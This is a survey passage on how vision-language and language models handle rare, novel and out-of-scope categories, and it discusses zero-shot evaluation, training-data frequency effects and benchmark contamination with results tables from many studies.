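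Adapting a model with an incomplete list of class names can reduce its accuracy even after the missing names are restored. In *Vocabulary-Incomplete Unsupervised Vision-Language Model Adaptation*, Qin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tuned CLIP on unlabelled pictures while withholding 30% of the class names, then tested it with all the names. Most adaptation methods train on CLIP's own predictions, so the model learns to assign pictures of the omitted classes to the listed names. Seven of nine existing methods left average accuracy below the 54.8% that CLIP reached without adaptation. The new method reached 57.7% by grouping the unlabelled pictures into clusters and using these in place of the missing names.

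### Chat models and missing answers

A chat model that accepts pictures can reply in its own words, so it could point out that none of the options is right. Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Unsolvable Problem Detection*, tested whether models of early 2024, which newer ones have long since replaced, would do this. They altered multiple-choice questions about pictures in three ways:

- They removed the correct answer (820 questions).
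- They replaced all the answers with unrelated ones (919 questions).
- They paired the question with an unrelated picture (356 questions).

A model scored a point only if it answered the original question correctly and declined to choose an option in the altered version. It had to succeed in every rotation of the options. Stating the missing answer in its own words also counted as success. The table gives results, in percent, for questions with the correct answer removed. The last two columns show the effect of adding "None of the above" to the options and of telling the model to reply that way if all the options were wrong.

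| Model | Original questions only | Both versions, no hint | With the extra option | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 (13 billion parameters) | 74.4 | 0.6 | 38.8 | 37.1 |
| CogVLM | 71.5 | 0.5 | 39.3 | 3.8 |
| LLaVA-NeXT (34 billion parameters) | 84.3 | 53.2 | 29.9 | 55.2 |
| GPT-4V | 80.0 | 49.0 | 50.5 | 56.1 |

Without a hint, LLaVA-1.5 and CogVLM almost always chose one of the wrong options. Adding "None of the above" helped them a great deal but made the larger LLaVA-NeXT perform much worse. The added option may not have caused the drop, because the same prompt also told the model to answer directly with a letter. Miyai and colleagues had found in preliminary tests that this instruction makes models much less likely to decline.

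Here too, scores were higher when the options were further from the truth. With the instruction, LLaVA-NeXT scored 72.5% when the picture had nothing to do with the question, but only 55.2% when the right answer was missing and the other options were still plausible. Training on unanswerable questions improved the results, but questions with the right answer removed remained difficult, especially for smaller models.

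## How do recent models fare on rare, new and unusual categories?

Newer models have narrowed the gap between common and rare categories, but the size of the improvement depends on the test. Larger CLIP models lost less accuracy on the rare concepts in Let It Wag!, whereas SAM 3 did no better than a 2023 detector on the specialist labels of Roboflow100-VL. Several more direct tests cover models released up to 2025, so their results don't describe the stronger systems available in late 2026.

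### A similarity threshold for 560 concepts

*What Remains OOD?* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares 37 vision-language models on a benchmark called OODConceptBench. All 37 match pictures with text as CLIP does, and the newest are versions of SigLIP 2. Luo and colleagues wrote 560 short phrases, 80 in each of seven groups, and collected pictures for them from web searches and image generators. They then used one small version of CLIP, ViT-B/32, to remove pictures that resembled ImageNet's standard categories or a set of 200 rarer ones, which left 30,752. A harder subset contains the 14,285 of these that the same model matched poorly with their own phrases.

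"Recognition" here doesn't mean choosing the right label. A model recognises a picture if the cosine similarity between the picture and its phrase exceeds a threshold, which Luo and colleagues set separately for each model:

1. Take 2,000 reference pictures from four standard datasets of digits, pets and common objects.
2. Find each reference picture's highest similarity to any of the benchmark's phrases.
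3. Set the threshold so that about 5% of the reference pictures exceed it.

Models need separate thresholds because their similarities lie on different scales. The thresholds ranged from 0.10 to 0.58.

A threshold and a choice between labels can give opposite results. Suppose a model's threshold is 0.30:

| Picture | Similarity to "zebra" | Similarity to "horse" | Recognised as a zebra? | Answer if choosing between the two |
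|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra at a waterhole | 0.31 | 0.33 | Yes | Horse |
| Zebra in fog | 0.28 | 0.22 | No | Zebra |

Recognition rates ranged from 1.3% to 79.8% on the full set and from 0.5% to 59.6% on the harder subset. The best and worst models both date from 2023. The averages by release year, in percent, don't rise steadily:

| Release year | Models | Full set | Harder subset |
|---|---|---|---|
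| 2021 | 5 | 61.6 | 22.8 |
| 2022 | 9 | 73.6 | 48.4 |
| 2023 | 16 | 62.9 | 41.1 |
| 2024 | 3 | 74.6 | 51.4 |
| 2025 | 4 | 72.5 | 52.4 |

Luo and colleagues conclude that later models aren't necessarily better at this task. That is true of these 37 models, but yearly averages are a poor measure of progress because each year includes different model families. The four models from 2025 are all SigLIP 2 networks of the same size, and the three from 2024 all belong to the DFN family. The 2023 average includes two DataComp models from small-scale training runs. Without them, the average on the harder subset would be 46.2%, only about two points below 2022.

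The 2021 figure is low partly because of how the harder subset was chosen. Three of that year's five models are versions of the CLIP design used to select it, so the subset consists of pictures that this design matches badly. Those three models scored between 10.6% and 15.3%, while the other two scored 35.8% and 37.4%.

The amount of training data seems to matter more than how recent a model is. A MetaCLIP model trained on 400 million image-text pairs recognised 36.2% of the harder subset, while one with the same type of image network, trained on the developers' full collection, recognised 58.3%.

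The seven groups also test quite different things. The table shows recognition, in percent.

| Group | All models, full set | All models, harder subset | 2021 models, full set | 2025 models, full set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts affected by the passage of time | 42.9 | 30.9 | 30.4 | 54.2 |
| Synthetic or fictional | 84.1 | 68.9 | 74.3 | 94.1 |
| Cultural blind spots | 69.9 | 38.9 | 77.8 | 66.2 |
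| Fine distinctions and textures | 57.4 | 24.6 | 56.4 | 59.5 |
| Unusual surroundings | 67.5 | 42.6 | 58.7 | 72.9 |
| Unusual viewpoint or scale | 67.5 | 47.2 | 60.3 | 69.8 |
| Misleading text in the picture | 79.0 | 53.5 | 74.8 | 84.2 |

The last three groups mainly test unusual conditions, so failures there don't necessarily involve a new category. The group affected by time had the lowest recognition rate on the full set but improved the most between 2021 and 2025. The fall on cultural concepts is probably due to the SigLIP family, whose earlier models were also weak on them. A DataComp model from 2023 recognised 88.9% of the pictures in that group.

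Every model did worse on the harder subset than on the full set, but this isn't evidence that the subset's concepts are newer. The subset still covers 519 of the 560 phrases, and these are no further in meaning from ImageNet's category names than the phrases in the full set. The two sets differ mostly in their pictures. Some pictures in the harder subset may not match their phrases, because Luo and colleagues left ordinary web-search errors for the automatic filters to remove, and a filter that selects mismatched pictures would tend to collect such errors. The selection is also sensitive to its settings. Changing the first filter's cut-off by up to 5% in either direction produced harder subsets ranging from 4,967 to 16,786 pictures.

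Image generators produced 52% of the full set, and a picture generated from a phrase may not match what the phrase describes.

OODConceptBench is useful for identifying the kinds of picture and phrase that CLIP-type models match weakly. Luo and colleagues define a concept as out-of-distribution for a model when the similarity between picture and phrase doesn't exceed the threshold. By that definition, a badly photographed horse could be out-of-distribution for a model trained on a million pictures of horses. The benchmark can't show whether the concepts were missing from the models' training data, because Luo and colleagues didn't search that data.

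### Familiar categories in unusual pictures

Outsiders can't inspect the training data of most leading models, so they can't verify that a category is new to a model. *OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026) therefore takes familiar categories from COCO, LVIS and two collections of street scenes, and looks for objects that are incidental to the picture or have an unusual form.

Lin and colleagues found these objects using CLIP and a second vision-language model, BLIP-2. An object counted as unusual for a model if the model gave its true category a low score or gave another category a higher one. Objects that were unusual for both models went into the hard set. Lin and colleagues then asked chat models two questions about each object, such as "Does this image contain a car?" and "Does this image not contain a car?", so a model that always answered yes would get 50%. The table shows accuracy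 in percent.

| Model | Ordinary examples | Hard examples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.0 | 65.1 |
| Gemini | 91.1 | 63.5 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision (11 billion parameters) | 92.7 | 66.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL (7 billion parameters) | 90.4 | 68.7 |
| InternVL2.5 (8 billion parameters) | 91.7 | 58.5 |

If GPT-4o guessed at random whenever it couldn't tell, it knew the answer to about 84% of the ordinary questions but only 30% of the hard ones. Unknown categories are very unlikely to explain this gap, since the hard examples involve things like cars and pedestrians. The models more often missed objects that were there, perhaps because many were small or in the background.

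When Lin and colleagues used two other models instead of CLIP and BLIP-2 to choose examples from the COCO pictures, the accuracy of the four chat models they retested changed by at most 2.2 points. This makes the result more robust than one that depends on a single CLIP model.

Asking for step-by-step reasoning had mixed effects. It raised Gemini's accuracy on the hard examples from 63.5% to 73.5%, which suggests that Gemini's first answers missed information it could get from the pictures. But it lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on ordinary examples from 92.0% to 78.1%.

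### Things that appeared after training

A car first shown to the public in 2024 can't appear in photographs collected in 2023. Categories that first appeared after a model's training data ends are therefore almost guaranteed to be new to it, and researchers don't have to search millions of captions to confirm that they were absent.

A photograph taken after a model's stated cut-off date may still show something the model encountered in training, because developers sometimes update a model after that date and because a new photograph may show something old. A new thing can also belong to an old category, so a model that has never encountered a particular new car can still correctly call it a car.

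Garg, Farajtabar and colleagues (2023) built the largest of these time-split tests for *TiC-CLIP*. They dated 12.7 billion image-text pairs by when each first appeared in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and used a sample from each year to test how well models match pictures with captions. OpenAI's CLIP, with training data up to 2020, did about as well as newer open models on standard benchmarks but was about 8% less accurate than them on pairs from 2021 and 2022. The gap was wider for captions that mention COVID-19.

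The newer models had an advantage because their training data came from the same archive as the test. But the pattern persisted when Garg and colleagues retrained such models without the test pairs.

Recent photographs of old categories caused much less trouble. On ImageNet's categories, CLIP's deficit was about 1%. It was larger for motor vehicles, at 4% according to the paper's main text and 7% according to its appendix. The typical appearance of an old category can also change. Pictures for ImageNet's "mask" category, for example, shifted from masquerade masks to surgical ones.

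Garg and colleagues also trained their own models on successive years of data. In one of their largest experiments, the models found the right match 68.5% of the time for pairs from the last year they had trained on, and 57.1% of the time for pairs from later years. When the answers were ImageNet categories, accuracy fell only from 56.7% to 54.3%. Both falls are somewhat exaggerated, because the average for later years gives extra weight to the earliest models, which had trained the least.

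Matching captions doesn't isolate the effect of new categories, because a caption from 2021 may combine an old object with a new event or new wording, and any of these could cause an error.

In newer tests, chat models answer direct questions about recent things. In *When Large Multimodal Models Confront Evolving Knowledge*, Jiang, Du and colleagues (2025) collected 4,494 subjects that had entered Wikipedia since 2024 and tested two models from 2023. LLaVA-1.5 answered 2.2% of the questions correctly and Qwen-VL-Chat 3.7%. In one example, a model named Porsche as the maker of a Xiaomi SU7, an electric car.

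When the researchers supplied a text summary containing the answer, the two models scored 55.4% and 47.8%, so missing facts account for much of the failure. A model could see that the SU7 is a car and still not know who makes it, which is not quite the same as failing to recognise a new category. A new Wikipedia entry can also describe something that existed long before the entry was written.

*Seeking and Updating with Live Visual Knowledge* (Fu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) tested more capable models on pictures published between April 2024 and May 2025. In the simpler questions, the model has to name a person, place, event or object. The table shows percentage accuracy on pictures from news articles.

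| Model | Stated end of training data | Without search | With text search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | June 2024 | 27.0 | 25.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | October 2024 | 26.2 | 24.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | January 2025 | 28.0 | 17.6 |

Text search didn't help, probably because a model has little to search for if it can't name what is in the picture. With a tool that could also search by image, GPT-4.1 reached 42.0%. For a working system, image search may be a more practical way to name new things than retraining, although it no longer tests what the model learned.

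These scores are low partly because Fu and colleagues removed every question that at least half of a group of four models could answer, and all three models in the table belonged to that group. Some of the pictures predate the models' cut-off dates, so not everything in the test was new to them. The questions are mostly about particular people, places and events, so they provide only indirect evidence about new kinds of object.

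### Naming an object without a list

A question about a car's maker has one right answer, but an ordinary object can have several correct names. This makes it harder to score a chat model that names objects in its own words. Conti, Mancini and colleagues (2025), in *On Large Multimodal Models as Open-World Image Classifiers*, asked 13 such models "What type of object is in this image?" about pictures from ten datasets, without giving them any labels to choose from. They scored the answers in four ways:

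| Score | How it works | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Text inclusion | The answer must contain the exact label | Rejects "sofa" for "couch" |
| Judgement by a language model | Llama 3.2 decides whether the answer fits the label | May accept an answer that is too general |
| Similarity of the whole answer | Cosine similarity between text embeddings of answer and label | Penalises long answers |
| Similarity of the best part | The same, but for the part of the answer closest to the label | Can reward a wrong answer that is close in meaning |

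An earlier study, *Why are Visually-Grounded Language Models Bad at Image Classification?* (2024), scored answers by text inclusion. The choice of score can completely change the conclusion, as the results for Qwen2-VL (7 billion parameters) show. The last column gives CLIP's accuracy when it chose from the dataset's own labels. All figures are percentages.

| Type of dataset | Qwen2-VL, text inclusion | Qwen2-VL, judged by Llama | CLIP, with the list |
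|---|---|---|---|
| Common objects and scenes | 46.4 | 78.7 | 76.4 |
| Textures, actions and satellite images | 10.3 | 42.6 | 56.0 |
| Flowers, dishes and pets | 34.6 | 64.0 | 85.0 |
| Models of car and aircraft | 0.8 | 63.0 | 51.7 |

On cars and aircraft, Qwen2-VL almost never gave the exact label, but Llama accepted 63.0% of its answers. Many of these were probably correct but general, such as "car" for a particular make, model and year, so the score is not evidence that Qwen2-VL is better than CLIP at telling cars apart.

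Conti and colleagues separated the two kinds of success by calling an answer "correct and specific" only if Llama accepted it and its best-matching part was similar enough to the label. They admit that the similarity cut-off was arbitrary. Telling the models to be specific produced more wrong answers, but naming the subject, as in "What type of flower is in this image?", turned an average of 12.5% of the general answers into specific ones. The models could therefore identify some subjects more precisely than their first answers showed.

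*Large Multimodal Models as General In-Context Classifiers* (Garosi, Farina and colleagues, 2026) tested adding example pictures to the prompt. Models struggled when the information accompanying the examples was imperfect, but did better when a new procedure gave the examples provisional labels and repeatedly revised them.

Some apparent mistakes were reasonable answers about a different part of the picture. When Conti and colleagues used an image tagger to list everything visible, between 30% and 60% of the wrong answers they checked matched something on the list. With Llama used to grade the answers, only six of nearly 1,200 labels were missed by all 13 models. They included watercress and two cat breeds, the Birman and the Egyptian Mau. None of these is new, and all ten datasets are well known, so letting models answer freely removes the list of possible answers but does not make the categories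 new.

*Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026) scores free answers by converting each one to the ImageNet category name with the most similar text embedding, so "striped African horse" might count as "zebra". The table shows accuracy, in percent, on pictures with corrected labels. In the last column, models were given the list of category names, and any answer that wasn't on it was converted in the same way.

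| Model | Naming freely | Choosing from the list | Choosing, with off-list answers converted |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision | 70.6 | 52.8 | 62.8 |
| InternVL3.5 | 68.2 | 72.4 | 72.6 |

Half of the models tested did better when they named pictures freely than when they chose from a list, contrary to earlier work that scored answers by matching text. Scoring the same answers against ImageNet's original labels lowered LLaVA-OneVision's free-naming score by almost nine points, to 62.0%. The pictures were the same in both tests, so they can't explain why the model had difficulty with the list. Part of the difficulty came from answering with names that weren't on the list, and the rest may come from having to handle so many names in one prompt.

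## What does zero-shot evidence show for language models?

In work on language models, "zero-shot" usually means that the prompt contains an instruction but no worked examples, whether or not the training data included examples of the task. A model trained on millions of translations still translates "zero-shot" if the prompt includes no sample translation.

*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (2019), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-2, showed that a model trained only to predict the next word of web text could do several tasks without labelled examples. On CoQA, a set of questions about short passages, GPT-2 scored 55 out of 100 for overlap with the correct answers, without using any of the dataset's 127,000 training questions.

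*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced GPT-3 and defined zero-shot prompts in this way. It also defined one-shot prompts, which add one worked example, and few-shot prompts, which typically add 10 to 100. The model's weights stay the same in all three. On TriviaQA, a general-knowledge quiz, GPT-3 scored 64.3% zero-shot, 68.0% one-shot and 71.2% few-shot. Brown and colleagues deliberately left open whether GPT-3 learns a task from the prompt or recognises one from its training.

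Some prompts described as "zero-shot" did contain examples. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (Wei, Bosma and colleagues, 2021) reports, based on an email, that GPT-3's "zero-shot" prompts for two reading tests included other questions about the same passage, with answers.

### Making a text classifier from a prompt

A language model computes a probability for every possible next word. In rank classification, a developer ends the prompt with a question and compares the probabilities of the allowed answers. Suppose the prompt contains the film review "The plot made no sense" and asks whether it is positive or negative. If "negative" has a probability of 30% and "positive" 10%, the classifier answers "negative". It ignores the other 60%, which is spread over all other words.

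Synonyms can distort this comparison. If the probabilities are 20% for "bad", 12% for "negative" and 14% for "positive", the classifier answers "positive", even though the most probable of the three words is unfavourable. Wei and colleagues therefore listed the allowed answers in the prompt. Like CLIP with its query set, such a classifier makes the closed-set assumption, so it will label any text "positive" or "negative", even a recipe.

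*What is a protest anyway?* (2025) warns that a model given a label without a definition will fall back on the concept it learned in training. If a researcher counts strikes as protests and the model doesn't, its labels will look plausible but be wrong, whereas a human expert might have asked what the researcher meant.

### Holding out whole groups of tasks

In 2021, two teams tested language models on types of task they had left out of instruction tuning, the stage of training in which developers fine-tune a pretrained model on many tasks phrased as instructions. Wei and colleagues sorted 62 datasets into 12 groups, such as translation, sentiment analysis and natural language inference (deciding whether one statement follows from another). To test each group, they tuned a 137-billion-parameter model on the others, except any that were too similar. For example, the version tested on natural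 language inference wasn't tuned on recognising paraphrases.

They called the tuned model FLAN. The table compares its zero-shot accuracy, in percent, with that of the same model before tuning.

| Test | Chance | Before tuning | FLAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment of film reviews) | 50.0 | 51.0 | 92.6 |
| OpenbookQA (science questions) | 25.0 | 41.8 | 77.4 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder science questions) | 25.0 | 42.0 | 61.7 |
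| ANLI, round 1 (inference) | 33.3 | 39.6 | 47.7 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) | 50.0 | 81.0 | 80.2 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 25.0 | 57.0 | 56.4 |

The sentiment result helps explain the others. The untuned model performed at chance with no examples but reached 92.3% with five examples in the prompt. It could evidently judge sentiment already, and instruction tuning mainly taught it to do so when asked. This also fits the lack of improvement on HellaSwag, since pretraining had already taught the model to continue a text.

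FLAN beat zero-shot GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets. That count slightly overstates FLAN's zero-shot performance because Wei and colleagues used labelled development examples, where available, to choose the best prompt.

Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021), in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, avoided this by reporting the median over all their prompts. They held out four types of task from training, including inference and sentence completion. Their 11-billion-parameter model, T0, matched or beat GPT-3, which was about 16 times larger, on 9 of 11 held-out datasets. The wording still had a large effect, as removing the instructions from the HellaSwag prompts raised T0's median accuracy from about 34% to 58%.

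Wei and colleagues found that instruction tuning made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at held-out tasks, but Sanh and colleagues found that it helped a model with 3 billion. Sanh and colleagues suggest that their more varied prompts and different pretraining method may explain the difference.

Neither team could remove the held-out tasks from pretraining. Sanh and colleagues point out that many websites list trivia questions with their answers, which amounts to labelled training data for question answering. Wei and colleagues checked for copied test items by discarding every item that shared a run of roughly 13 words with the pretraining text, and accuracy on most datasets hardly changed. As with the duplicate search for CLIP, this check doesn't show that the type of task was new.

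Later work suggests that even this kind of check is too weak. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) argues that nobody has yet tested a language model while using an open training collection to verify that the training and test data were strictly separate.

### Common numbers and well-known facts

As with images and captions, accuracy on text tasks tends to rise with how often the terms in the task appear in the training data. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, studied this with arithmetic. They counted how often each number appears in the Pile, an 800-gigabyte public text collection, then tested GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model trained on it. The model had to add or multiply two numbers, the first below 100 and the second no higher than 50. The gap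 in the table is accuracy on the most common tenth of first numbers minus accuracy on the least common tenth.

| Task | Examples in the prompt | Accuracy (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 0 | 5.4 | 18.0 |
| Multiplication | 2 | 35.9 | 77.6 |
| Addition | 0 | 1.6 | 8.4 |
| Addition | 2 | 88.2 | 16.8 |

A model that had learned a general method of multiplication should do about equally well with 23 and 24. GPT-J's accuracy on these two numbers differed by more than 20 points. Even the "rare" numbers appeared millions of times in the Pile, GPT-J's training data.

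Part of the gap probably arises because the most common numbers include small and round ones, which are easier to multiply. When the prompt contained eight examples, GPT-J also converted decades to years almost perfectly, with little difference between common and rare numbers. That task only requires appending a zero, so the model may have learned a general rule. GPT-J is a small model from 2021, so its error rates are weak evidence about current models.

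In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) compared models' accuracy on factual quiz questions with the number of pretraining documents that mention both the subject of the question and the answer. For a question about Marie Curie's birthplace, these would be documents that mention both Curie and Warsaw. Models were more accurate on questions with more such documents. Larger models did better on rare facts, but Kandpal and colleagues estimated that the models of 2022 would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to answer questions about the rarest facts well. When a model could look up documents, its accuracy depended less on how often a fact appeared in the pretraining data.

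Nobody can work out an obscure poet's birthplace by reasoning, so a model that never trained on the fact could give the right answer only by chance. But a product can be calculated however rarely the numbers appear in the training data, so a large effect of frequency on multiplication accuracy suggests that the model relied partly on recall.

### Separating recall from generalisation

Researchers can test this more directly when a model's training text is public. *Generalization v.s. Memorization* (2024) defines memorisation as the correlation between a model's output probabilities and the statistics of its training text. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) describes how to calculate this for the words of a correct answer:

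1. Find the longest run of words before the answer word that also occurs in the training text.
2. Count which words follow that run. If "the capital of France is" occurs 100 times and "Paris" follows 90 times, the predicted probability of "Paris" is 90%.
3. Compute the rank correlation between these predictions and the language model's own probabilities.

According to the survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), work of this kind found the strongest memorisation in factual question answering, where it increased with model size. In translation and reasoning, models tended to produce more novel outputs. This fits the contrast between facts and calculations, but a low correlation doesn't prove generalisation, because a model can also reword an idea from its training text.

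Tools that search for exact wording have the same limitation. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) traces a model's output to matching passages in trillions of tokens of training text. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that OLMoTrace often failed to identify the source of longer pieces of code after someone had renamed the variables, because each new name interrupts the match. The lack of a match is therefore weak evidence that a passage was absent from the training data, although a match does show that it was present.

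### Test questions in the training data

If a model trained on a test's questions and answers, its score partly measures memory, a problem researchers call contamination. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) looked for contamination in four base models, which have been pretrained but have not had later training such as instruction tuning. Each model received a few solved examples and a test question, and continued writing after its answer. Some then wrote out other questions from the same test with the correct answers, and one reproduced a typing error from the original.

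The table shows how much of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, each model reproduced. It also gives the average score on 20 benchmarks before and after counting every reproduced item as wrong.

| Base model | HumanEval reproduced (%) | Average score | Score without credit for reproduced items |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1 | 78.0 | 76.5 |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7 | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8 | 80.0 | 75.0 |
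| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3 | 85.2 | 68.6 |

After the adjustment, ERNIE falls from first place to last. The adjusted score isn't an estimate of what the model would have scored without the leak, because ERNIE could presumably have solved some of the reproduced problems anyway. The method can also miss contamination, since it counts only items that a model reproduces in full.

Spiesberger and colleagues searched the training data of Olmo 3, an open model, for reworded equivalents of test questions. The search covered all the data from the later stages of training and a 1% sample of the pretraining data. They found equivalents for 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a set of programming contest problems, and for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. None of the standard filters they tried removed more than 6.5% of these equivalents.

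Training on equivalents of some test questions can also improve accuracy on the others. Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half the questions in MuSR, a reasoning test based on short stories. Accuracy on the other half rose from 66% to between 86% and 88%. In a more realistic experiment, each duplicated question had four equivalents among 10,000 training examples. In all three models tested, accuracy on the other half was 10 to 11 percentage points higher than after training without equivalents.

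They call this "shallow generalisation" because the improvement mostly didn't extend to related tests. The evidence that the improvement is shallow is weaker than the evidence that it occurred. The related test for MuSR was so hard that Olmo 3 scored close to chance on it with or without the extra training. The improvement did extend to a related test in the programming experiment, where training on reworded MBPP problems raised accuracy on HumanEval from 55% to 67%.

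### New, altered and invented questions

The simplest protection against contamination is to write new questions and keep them private. The questions in *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026), which are about companies' annual reports, stayed off the public web until publication. As a further check, the paper compares models with different training cut-offs. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) generates new problems automatically, then tests whether models can reconstruct a part of a problem that they shouldn't be able to infer from the rest. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 managed this much less often for the new problems than for those in existing benchmarks. However, a new question can still be of a type that models saw often in training.

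Researchers can also alter questions that a model may have memorised. MaxxBench changes the requirements or starting code of 89 programming tasks. When *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated this test, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the altered ones, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%. Familiarity with the originals may explain the drops, though the altered tasks could also be harder. Both models kept about four-fifths of their original success rate, so memorised solutions can't account for most of that rate.

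We can be more confident that a label is new to a model if the category is invented. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) tested a classifier that sorts benchmark questions by subject. Its developers invented a subject called "Magic" with eight subcategories, and had GPT-5 write questions such as what the spell "Lumora Spiralis" does. With descriptions of the new categories in the prompt, the classifier assigned 94.1% of 102 questions to the right subject and 82.3% to the right subcategory. Without the descriptions, it scored zero on both.

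The zero is expected, because the classifier had never been given the new labels. The 82.3% is more informative, because the model had to tell eight new subcategories apart. The test shows that a model can apply new labels from a description, but it is weaker evidence that a model can learn an unfamiliar concept, since stories about spells are common in ordinary text. Brown and colleagues had earlier shown that GPT-3 could use made-up words in sentences after a single definition, which has the same limitation if the definition describes something familiar.

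### Text that fits no category

The closest equivalent of open-set recognition for text is out-of-scope intent detection. An intent is what a user wants an app to do, so "what's my balance?" has the intent "account balance". A request is out of scope if it matches none of the intents the app supports.

Rodrigues and Vas (2026), in *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?*, compared RoBERTa, a small language model fine-tuned on labelled requests, with Claude Haiku 4.5, which received only a list of intents. They used CLINC150, a dataset with 150 intents and 1,000 out-of-scope test requests. In one experiment, they split the intents between two imaginary apps and trained RoBERTa on the first. It scored 96.8% on that app and 0% on the other, whose labels it couldn't output. Claude scored 94.3% on the first app and 93.9% on the second. This shows that supplying labels in a prompt is useful in practice,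 but CLINC150 has been public since 2019 and may have been in Claude's training data.

The rejection results, in percent, come from the full set of intents. RoBERTa had also trained on some examples labelled "out of scope".

| Model | Accuracy on in-scope requests | Out-of-scope requests rejected |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 96.0 | 58.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, zero-shot | 89.2 | 85.6 |

Claude caught many more out-of-scope requests than RoBERTa, but it also rejected more in-scope ones. Judging by the published scores, Claude wrongly rejected about 160 of the 4,500 in-scope requests, compared with about ten for RoBERTa. Some of Claude's advantage may therefore come from rejecting requests more readily. Comparing the models at several thresholds, or by AUROC, would show whether Claude is also better at telling the two kinds of request apart.

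A chat model should also decline some questions on familiar subjects, such as those that rest on a false premise or leave out necessary information. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets of such questions. Larger models were hardly better at declining to answer. Fine-tuning for reasoning made models 24% worse at declining on average, even in mathematics and science, where that training usually improves their answers. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models often carry internal information about whether a problem is solvable but still fail to decline the unsolvable ones. These results cover models released by mid-2025, so newer models may do better.
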